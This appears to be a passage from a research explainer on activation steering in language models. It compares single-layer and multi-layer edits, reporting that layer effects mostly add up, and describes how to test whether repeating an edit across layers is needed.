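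The researchers also tested whether layers work better in particular combinations by trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question. On average, the best set was at most about 2.6 points better than combining the three layers that worked best individually. Joint effects between pairs of layers were about a hundredth as large as the effects of single layers. So in these models the effects mostly add up, and when they do, editing several layers has no special advantage at a fixed total size. Among questions where the model was not already almost certain of the matching answer, a third of the best sets in Llama and 61% in Aya contained an early layer with practically no effect.

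Choosing layers separately for each question may not be necessary. As a control, the researchers picked two fixed sets of three layers, one for questions where they predicted "yes" and one for questions where they predicted "no". With the same rule for when to stop adding layers, these sets matched or beat the full method in 19 of 24 combinations of model, trait and strength schedule. Much of the apparent need for input-specific layers therefore comes from needing to know which answer the edit should favour. This may not carry over to open-ended text, where no single word shows whether an edit has worked.

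### When one layer is enough

It is hard to judge from existing comparisons whether an edit needs several layers, because few include the best single layer at its best strength. For example, the four-layer joy edit in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* had about 3.6 times the effect of layer 18 alone. But it also added four full-sized vectors, so this is roughly what we would expect if the layers' effects simply added up.

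The number of settings tried also affects comparisons between single-layer and multi-layer edits. A 32-layer model has 32 single layers and 4,960 sets of three, so the best score among the sets is more likely to be due to chance. A fair test would follow the same procedure as a well-designed layer sweep and try the same number of settings for each kind of edit.

Editing one layer should be enough if the edit lasts until the layers that use the concept, other tokens don't restore the original value, and an edit strong enough to work doesn't damage the text. The sycophancy edit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the mean-difference edit in *Stories in Space* both seem to have met these conditions. In *Stories in Space*, changing the edit's direction was an alternative to editing more layers.

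Repeating the edit at several layers has a clearer purpose in a network like the Othello model, where each new layer can recover the old board from earlier moves. It may also help if no single layer can tolerate an edit of the necessary strength, or if layers far apart use the same concept. An experimenter can test whether the repetition is needed by removing the edits one at a time and adjusting the strength of the rest after each removal. If one edit can match the effect of all of them, the others were only adding to the total strength.
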